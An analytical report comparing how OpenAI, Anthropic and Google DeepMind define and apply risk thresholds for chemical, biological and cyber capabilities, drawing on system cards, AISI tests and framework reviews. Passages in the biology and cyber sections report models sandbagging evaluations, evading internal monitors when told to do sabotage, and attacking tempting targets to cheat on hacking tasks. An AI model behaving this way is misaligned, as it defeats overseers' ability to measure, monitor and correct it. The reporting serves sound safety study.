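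Fixed baselines have the opposite problem, since sooner or later every model crosses them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) treats all three models in the family as High in biology and chemistry: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. This is probably right against a 2021 baseline, but the label no longer separates a company's strongest model from its cheapest. Further gains in ability can show up only when a model reaches the next threshold.

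### New weapons

Anthropic has worded its upper threshold three ways in little more than a year. The original version, added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced" states with their weapons programmes. By early 2026 the threshold covered models that could help "threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

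Since 26 May 2026 this threshold, CB-2, has described a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could carry out the whole project, from design to use, without one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes.

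A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, if it can either "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or complete the full process of engineering or making a threat "without human intervention".

The two companies are clearly worried about related things, but a model could cross one line and not the other:

- **A model that works alone on a known weapon:** OpenAI's second route does not require a new weapon. A model that could produce a known one from start to finish without people would be Critical at OpenAI, and it could stay below Anthropic's upper threshold.
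- **A model that supplies one missing piece:** If a model gave an expert the last bit of help needed to develop something new, that could be enough for Critical. Anthropic would look for a model that could replace the rare specialist across the whole project.
- **A new weapon with limited reach:** Anthropic's threshold concerns weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. OpenAI requires only that the threat be "highly dangerous", which could describe something much smaller.

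On the wording alone, OpenAI's upper threshold looks easier to cross. It also has heavier consequences, because it can halt development. Anthropic plans wider protections at its own threshold. It also intends to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them early.

Google DeepMind has one threshold for chemical and biological weapons and none above it, so a model that could help specialists design a new weapon would get the same label as one that could help beginners with an existing weapon. Read strictly, the threshold might not apply to the first model, because a well-funded expert team is not a "low to medium resourced" actor. Such a model would probably still meet the threshold by helping groups with fewer resources, but the label would not show which kind of help it was based on.

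The missing level also affects security. Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft, its "level 2+", for every model past this threshold. Anthropic recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft for models that help with known weapons, but roughly level 4 on the same RAND scale for models that help with new ones. It adds that the protection needed depends on how capable the likely thieves are.

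### The trouble with "significant help"

Anthropic reworded its upper threshold in May 2026 after finding that the old wording covered too much. In April, it had written in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that if the wording was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy addressed. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, but said it would probably revise the text. Anterola and colleagues quote the passage about the "face value" reading.

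Anthropic had therefore judged the model by the threshold's purpose rather than its wording. This is a sensible way to handle a badly drafted rule, and the company was open about it. But Anthropic had written the rule, tested the model and then decided which matches with the wording counted. An outsider applying the published text would have reached the opposite verdict on Opus 4.7, and on other companies' models as well.

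The new wording narrows the threshold in one way and widens it in another. A model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which is much harder than helping significantly. But the weapon only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the old wording required far more. A model that could replace such a specialist on a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold, but might not have crossed the old one.

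The July 2026 version still has the words "significantly help" in its lower threshold, CB-1. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic had said that for this threshold, too, it was hard to be confident whether a model passes. The ambiguity makes little practical difference to Anthropic, which already applies ASL-3 protections to its leading models. It matters more to anyone who wants to use CB-1 as a common standard, because a company that had not yet applied such protections could read the wording more narrowly.

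### How sure does a developer have to be?

In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its lower threshold, under a rule it had adopted in October 2024. Until then the company had specified tests in advance to show whether a model was near a threshold. It came to think that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, so it replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Under such a rule, a developer that cannot make the case has to act as though the model has reached the threshold.

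OpenAI arrived at the same point that June, when its executives said they expected coming models to reach High for biological weapons, as Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune's summary of the story described this as OpenAI's "highest risk tier", but the highest tier was Critical.

OpenAI made the first such designation on 17 July, in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It used almost the same sentence for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI presented its precaution as a choice, whereas Anthropic's followed from its policy.

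Google DeepMind, by contrast, assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its threshold in November 2025. The model may have been less capable in this field than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind may also have set a higher bar, since it looks for additional harm on a severe scale, or it may have wanted more proof. The three verdicts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a developer that assigns a precautionary "High" is unsure whether its model has crossed the threshold, while one that reports "below the threshold" is confident that its model has not.

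The case for precaution is that failing to protect a dangerous model is worse than protecting a harmless one. Protecting a harmless model means that some biologists are refused help needlessly and the company pays for filters and security it did not need, whereas someone may use an unprotected dangerous model to kill a great many people. But labels given as a precaution are less informative, and a developer that gives them can look more dangerous than a rival that waits for proof.

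These are the main verdicts so far:

| Date | Model | Verdict | How the developer put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Past the lower threshold, now called CB-1 | Provisional, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | A precaution, without "definitive evidence" |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | The same |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below CBRN uplift level 1 | Did not reach the threshold |
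| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Past CB-1, below CB-2 | CB-1 kept from earlier models; CB-2 not passed, on the intended reading |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | OpenAI is "treating" them as High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High | Both "meet" the threshold |

The wording changes in the last row, where OpenAI says it "determined" that both models meet the High threshold (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A year and a half after it first warned about High, OpenAI no longer presents the label as a precaution.

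OpenAI seems more likely to have stopped hedging because it had gathered enough evidence over several generations of models than because GPT-6.2 Astra made a sudden leap. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested Astra for OpenAI before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change".

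SecureBio's most important finding was that an early variant of the model, tested with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. These results did not affect the High label, which OpenAI assigns before it considers safeguards.

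The doubt is now about whether models have reached Critical. In April 2026 OpenAI said its tests ruled out that level for GPT-5.5, but Anterola and colleagues found that the company had not yet published tests that could show a model had reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a separate section on tests for Critical biological capability.

The card also covers exploratory tests of general scientific ability, several of which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it has to invent new methods in computational biology, and in a third it carries out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. A model that did well on all of these would be a strong research assistant, but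 whether it could enable an expert to develop a dangerous new weapon would remain a matter of judgment.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests and made small progress on the Critical-level ones. He doubts that the models belong at Critical but is not confident. One of his worries is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in experiments that pushed the earlier Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without them noticing. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did this on biology tests of its own accord.

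This matters a good deal for a verdict of "below Critical", because a low score is the main evidence. In 2025 OpenAI labelled its models High when it could not rule out that they had reached the threshold. If it applied the same standard to Critical, it would have to be confident that the low scores reflect what the model can do. Mowshowitz is less worried than he might be because Astra is already Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI has to protect it during development whatever it decides about biology.

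## Why did similar cyber capabilities get different designations?

In April 2026, two models completed a simulated attack on a company network that no earlier model had finished. OpenAI designated its model, GPT-5.5, as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave its model, Claude Mythos Preview, no cyber designation, although the model did at least as well on the test and was available to far fewer people. Most of the difference in designation comes from the companies' rules. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, and Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by how much harm a model would add. Anthropic's scaling policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026.

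### Ability at OpenAI, added harm at Google DeepMind

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences), or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws.

Critical requires more independence and harder targets. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

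Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, Cyber uplift level 1. In the September 2025 wording, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, the expected harm is $50 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $100 million. If it also makes attacks so easy that criminals try 10,000 times, it adds $1.45 billion. OpenAI's label would be the same in both cases because the model gives each attacker the same help. Google DeepMind could reasonably put the model below its threshold in the first case and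 above it in the second.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but that a model could reach High at OpenAI before it reached Google DeepMind's threshold. They find no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical at either of the other two companies.

Cyber thresholds also vary among other developers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares them across a wider set of frameworks. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. At Microsoft, a model can be Critical if it helps well-resourced experts use new strategies against hardened targets, which is close to OpenAI's meaning. It can also be Critical if it gives a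 low-skilled person meaningful help in exploiting major flaws, which a much less capable model might do.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. One of its conditions is that a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth or less. Meta's list of outcomes includes large-scale automated fraud, which OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not mention.

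### What happened to Anthropic's cyber threshold

In version 2.2 of its policy, which applied until February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either point.

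None of the four later versions restored it, according to the changelog at the end of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to the version list on Anthropic's website.

Anthropic addresses cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet the requirements of SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers "cyber offense" alongside weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers for each risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that Anthropic does not explicitly link these tiers to thresholds. Still, the statement that Anthropic has no cyber threshold is accurate only for its scaling policy, and its staff assess models for cyber risk.

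The split may reflect the scale of harm that each document addresses. Anthropic reserves its scaling policy for the most severe dangers, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions of catastrophe to separate documents. Most cyberattacks fall well short of that scale. This is only a partial explanation, though, because an attack on critical infrastructure could be extremely destructive, and version 2.2 of the policy had listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk.

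### The simulated network attack

The April comparison uses a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In this simulation, named "The Last Ones", a model must attack a company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Unlike AISI's simpler tests, which each measure one skill, the simulation requires a model to carry out a long plan of connected steps.

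AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. It finished in 2 of 10 attempts and also averaged 22 steps, according to figures Anterola and colleagues collected from OpenAI's system card. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10.

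Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's early result of 2 in 10 with a later result of 6 in 10 for a stronger version of Mythos Preview. The two models' first results differ by only one attempt.

Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models with confidence. Anterola and colleagues calculate that 2 successes in 10 could come from a model with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%. For 6 in 10, the same method gives a range of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps the first. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

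The two models also performed similarly on other tests. AISI has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a tight limit on how much text the models could process, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. But Mythos Preview seems to have been better at turning flaws into working exploits. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put it about seven months ahead of the trend in this skill, but found its lead in discovering flaws less clear.

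OpenAI's High label did not depend on the simulation. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, when no model had finished the simulation. GPT-5.3 Codex, released that month, averaged about 11 steps. In August OpenAI wrote that its earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been High rather than Critical, so the label covers a wide range of ability.

Finishing the simulation also does not settle whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of High. That definition mentions "reasonably hardened targets", and the simulation includes none. The simulated network has no active defenders, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and they start with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A developer would need additional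 evidence to justify a High designation, such as a model's record in finding and exploiting flaws in real software.

The result also depends on the tester's limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A developer that set a lower limit could see no completions and report the model as less capable. Proposals to use the simulation as a common minimum threshold, as Anterola and colleagues suggest, would therefore have to fix the token limit.

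### How Anthropic protected a model without a label

Because OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, it had to safeguard the model before releasing it. For its cyber-capable models, the company combines refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and later checks for abuse. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for advanced security work, only to vetted security companies and researchers.

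Anthropic had no such obligation in cybersecurity, but it restricted Mythos Preview more tightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access through Project Glasswing to selected organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to limit a new model in this way.

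A footnote in the card says that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the model's risks from weapons, misalignment and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. That assessment did not cover the ability that worried the company most. Five days earlier, in version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic had clarified that it was free to pause development or take similar measures even when the policy did not require them.

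Before letting staff use an early version of the model widely, Anthropic also held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done before. It made the model available internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

Anthropic relied on choosing outside users carefully and monitoring what they did. It used classifiers based on signals from inside the model to detect three kinds of activity: uses that are almost never legitimate, risky uses that may be legitimate, and common security work that could occasionally do harm. The classifiers did not block anything, because the partners were trusted defenders and blocking would have prevented them from doing the work they had been given access to do. In future public models with strong cyber abilities, Anthropic planned to block the first kind of use, and the second kind in many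 or most cases.

In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a public model with such restrictions. It automatically passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic explained at the launch that Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, and that only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it at first.

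Some critics thought the caution around Mythos Preview was excessive. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, summarized their argument in June: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The launch is some evidence that a public release with safeguards can go well, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened without them. A serious attack might also take longer than two months to prepare or come to light.

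Because there was no label, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any cyber commitment in its scaling policy, so outsiders had to rely on the company's judgment at the time. OpenAI, by contrast, had committed in writing to protect a High model. But these facts do not show which company's model was safer to release. To judge that, a reviewer would need information the labels do not contain: how often the vetting lets in someone dangerous, how often people get around the filters and monitors, and how hard it would be to steal the weights or take over a legitimate user's account.

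### Astra and the Critical label

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, citing several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used far less text. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

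OpenAI also relied on the expert-led trials in which Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These trials are strong evidence of ability, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few targets in detail. It had to infer that the same skill would carry over to others, which seems reasonable, but means that even a threshold about ability leaves room for interpretation.

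By the same standard, Mythos Preview might have been close to Critical in April. Anthropic reported that it could find zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with very little human direction, and that in many cases it turned them into working exploits. But outside testers found that it could not discover any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain software. OpenAI might have classified the model as Critical, or as High but close to Critical, a decision Anthropic never had to make.

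OpenAI's safeguards for Astra address both misuse by people and harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. OpenAI measured the improvement on its own test requests, so its refusal rates cannot be used to compare Astra's safeguards directly with Anthropic's.

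To test for unwanted actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Attacking those targets would be cheating on the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that a model that shows no failures in such tests may still be unreliable in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

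The Critical label also required safeguards for use inside the company. Astra models had to pass an alignment test before OpenAI's staff could use them, and OpenAI restricted access at first, then widened it. Anthropic did a similar 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, although no rule required it.

The public version of Astra came with extra checks that could slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced security functions from the first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published cyber scores reflect what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate the capabilities available to ordinary users.

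| Model | Cyber label | Who got the least restricted access | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | High | Vetted security companies and researchers, through GPT-5.5-Cyber | The model with refusals, filters and checks for abuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None in the scaling policy | Partners in Project Glasswing | No access |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | None in the scaling policy | A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, through Mythos 5 | Fable 5, which passes risky requests to a weaker model |
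| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical | A small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow | The model with stronger refusals and monitors that can stop a task |

By September the two companies had similar arrangements, with a restricted model for the public and a less restricted one for vetted defenders. OpenAI gave Astra its highest label, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 none. The companies' labels were on different scales, so this difference does not show that Astra was far more capable than Mythos 5.

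### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic could call a model like Astra

That autumn, Anthropic's scaling policy had no designation for this level of cyber ability. Under version 3.4, a Claude model that matched Astra on every test would have crossed no cyber threshold. The sabotage threshold might have applied, but it covers what the model itself might do, not a criminal's use of the model to attack someone else. Anthropic could still have placed the model in a cyber risk tier under its compliance framework.

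Google DeepMind's highest cyber level was Cyber uplift level 1, which had an alert threshold below it. Neither of the company's Tracked Capability Levels covers cyberattacks. Models like GPT-5.5 and Astra could therefore both be "at the cyber CCL", even though OpenAI would rate them one level apart. Either could also fall short of the CCL if Google DeepMind judged that the added harm would not be severe.

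Google DeepMind's framework would also impose fewer obligations than OpenAI's while such a model was in development, though the company might well take extra precautions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

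## What can outside reviewers and regulators not do when the terms differ?

Outside reviewers can compare the wording of companies' frameworks, but they can seldom tell from the labels which of two models is more dangerous or better protected. Regulators have the same problem when they want one rule for every developer. Developers have it too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that depend partly on what their rivals do.

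### Ranking a "High" model against one under "ASL-3"

A reviewer who reads that OpenAI's model A is "High" and that Anthropic runs model B under "ASL-3" needs at least seven facts to judge which model deserves more concern. The information below comes from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the two companies' system cards.

| Fact needed | Model A, "High" | Model B, "ASL-3" | Public? |
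|---|---|---|---|
| What the label names | An ability | A set of protections | Yes |
| Domain | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, though for A only in the system card |
| Who gets help (in biology) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background | Yes |
| Baseline (in biology) | The tools of 2021 | None stated for known weapons | For A only |
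| Safeguards counted? | No | The label refers to the safeguards | Yes |
| Standard of evidence | A precaution for some models, a firm finding for others | A precaution when Anthropic first used it | In part: companies publish conclusions and many scores, but often not the tests |
| Consequence | Strong security, plus safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity | Filters, access rules and security already in place | In part: companies list the measures but reveal less about how well they work |

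The reviewer can't directly rank the two models in the first row, because one label describes an ability and the other a set of protections. But the reviewer can ask why Anthropic protects B in this way. The usual answer is that Anthropic believes B has crossed its threshold for known weapons, or cannot rule it out. If A is High in biology, both companies are treating their models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but the reviewer still can't tell which model would help more. If A is High only in cybersecurity, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with, because Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold.

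To rank the two models by ability, the reviewer would need results from the same tests under the same conditions. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot inspect, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A score of 80% on one company's private test cannot be compared with a score of 60% on another's. Outside testers can provide some comparable results, as the UK AI Security Institute did in April 2026 when it tested both companies' models on the same simulated cyberattack. But they need access to the models, preferably with the filters switched off, and the developer decides whether to grant it.

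Ranking the models by the risk that remains after safeguards is harder still. In an invented example, A raises an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, but its safeguards stop 95 out of 100 attackers, so it adds half a point on average. B raises the chance by only four points, but its safeguards stop 80 out of 100, so it adds 0.8 points. A is more capable but safer to release. If B's safeguards stopped 90 attackers, B would add 0.4 points and the ranking would flip. If thieves stole both sets of weights, the safeguards would no longer matter and A would be far more dangerous.

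So the answer depends on how well the safeguards work, and fairly small differences can change it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results, but each company tests its own safeguards with its own requests. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes OpenAI's framework for not setting a level of assurance that safeguards must reach, and says that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

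A rule for "High" models would miss B, and a rule requiring "ASL-3 or equivalent" would need someone to decide what counts as equivalent. If companies reported two High models and three ASL-3 models in one year, a regulator could not add them up to learn how many models can help with weapons. The regulator also could not assume that a model without a label is low-risk, because the company may have no label for that domain.

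Reviewers also have to make sure they are reading the right document. Anthropic has its scaling policy and a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI added a second document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework, which contains High and Critical, remained the foundation.

### What reviewers compare instead

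Reviewers have mostly responded by comparing the companies' policies. METR took the simplest approach in its December 2025 survey, listing nine elements a policy might contain, recording which of the twelve policies had each one, and printing the relevant passages one after another. Nine policies, all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, had capability thresholds. Nine stated how often the company would test its models, and seven promised to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

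METR's count includes Meta's outcome threshold and xAI's test scores alongside thresholds based on ability, so it shows only that a policy has a threshold of some kind. METR cautions that each policy "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management".

OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft would call roughly the same person, with an education in science or engineering, a "medium-skilled actor". Both companies therefore rate a model High if it gives this person meaningful help with a known weapon. But if a model significantly lowers the barriers for someone with low skill, Microsoft rates it Critical. OpenAI would still rate it High, because its Critical level requires either a new kind of weapon or a model that can do all the work without people. A reviewer who assumed that "High" and "Critical" mean the same thing at both companies would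 misjudge this second model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, went further and graded the same twelve companies' frameworks. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. One researcher marked the first three areas, another marked governance, and two more checked all the marks for consistency. Firm promises received higher marks than phrases such as "we may consider".

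Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and a company that copied the best passage on every criterion from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 54%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

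Their findings on thresholds help explain why the example of models A and B is so hard to resolve:

- **Acceptable risk:** All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. None expressed it as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely.
- **Capability thresholds:** Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on them. Many frameworks used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful.
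- **Safeguards:** No company set a measurable standard, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.

These marks rate the quality of a document, not how high its thresholds are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. For example, one developer might act when a model would let one novice in a thousand make a weapon, and another only when it would let half of them do so. Both thresholds are precise and could earn full marks, but the second would let much more dangerous models through.

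The ranking also depends on what reviewers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on threat modelling and monitoring after release. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, rates Google DeepMind above Meta. The index uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers many practices outside the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The three assessments measure different things, so all of their results can be correct, but none of them shows whether Google DeepMind or Meta would act sooner on a model that helps with weapons.

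Jackson and colleagues found that many cyber thresholds lacked a clear baseline for phrases such as "sufficient uplift". They worry that developers who compare new models with earlier AI, rather than with people working without AI, will gradually come to treat rising danger as normal. This criticism fits Meta and Amazon well, but Google DeepMind less well, because its cyber baseline excludes generative AI. OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no comparison, according to Anterola and colleagues.

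Jackson and colleagues also found that companies often fail to specify whether they are assessing a model on its own or in the hands of a particular attacker. A model that cannot break into a well-defended network when a beginner uses it might do so when an expert does. If one company tests with experts and another without, they could report equally capable models as being on opposite sides of the threshold.

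Even careful comparisons can preserve the confusion between terms. Jackson and colleagues' table of cyber thresholds uses the companies' own terms, so it labels as "Critical" both OpenAI's upper level and the only threshold at each of Google DeepMind, Amazon and Magic. A reader of the table alone would probably match Google DeepMind's threshold with OpenAI's Critical, but Anterola and colleagues match it with OpenAI's High.

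### When the threshold itself changes

Comparing one developer's terms over time raises similar problems. Google DeepMind described its September 2025 definitions as sharper, but Stelling and colleagues judged them less precise. The company's earlier threshold for speeding up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". The company also merged two cyber thresholds that had included numerical benchmarks into one without them. Both descriptions could be fair, since Google DeepMind may have focused on the most serious threats while removing figures that outsiders could check.

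OpenAI made a similar change. Jackson and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber tasks. The 2025 version has no such figure, and they could not find out why.

xAI's case shows why this matters. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of its framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber. The final framework appeared in August without them. Outsiders could notice the problem only because the draft had been specific. With a vaguer draft, there would have been nothing to exceed.

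Such changes may also reflect what a company has learned, but outsiders can judge that only if the company explains them. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its changes when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The marks they gave the policy are out of date because they apply to the previous version, as does METR's survey.

### Developers have to judge their rivals too

The same gaps affect companies that want to compare themselves with competitors. The three developers that report most fully on these thresholds all have clauses that refer to competitors, and applying each clause requires facts that the competitors' labels don't contain.

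| Developer and version | What the clause provides for | What the company must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | If it is clearly in the lead, it delays its work until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Whether any rival will soon have a model past Anthropic's automated-research threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | If all rivals with such models can make that argument, it matches or exceeds their protections, and delays if necessary | Whether every one of those rivals has a strong argument |
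| Anthropic, July 2026 | If a rival has a much better safeguard, it makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | How much better the safeguard is, and what it cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | How dangerous the rival's model is, and how well the rival protects it |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | It may accept weaker security, or judge that its own release adds little risk | Whether the rival's model is as capable, and how well the rival protects it |

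Anthropic's clauses replaced an older one. Until February 2026, its policy allowed it to lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that explains the rewrite and gives its author's personal views, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if others did not keep similar ones. Google DeepMind's clause is newer. Stelling and colleagues found nothing like it in the version before September 2025.

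As far as its published documents show, OpenAI's clause is still in force, along with its promises to announce any such reduction and to remain more protective than the rival.

These conditions are hard to check from outside. OpenAI can test a rival's public model, but the rival's filters will probably make the model seem less capable than it is without them. OpenAI cannot see how well the rival guards the weights. It can learn most about a model whose weights anyone may download, because it can remove that model's safeguards itself.

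A rival's announcements help only a little. Anthropic's first two clauses depend on its own automated-research threshold. Automation can cross that threshold by doubling the speed of AI progress, whereas OpenAI's speed test for Critical requires a fivefold increase. OpenAI could therefore describe a model as High when Anthropic would consider it past the threshold. Anthropic admits that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to determine whether its conditions apply and will have to use its best judgment.

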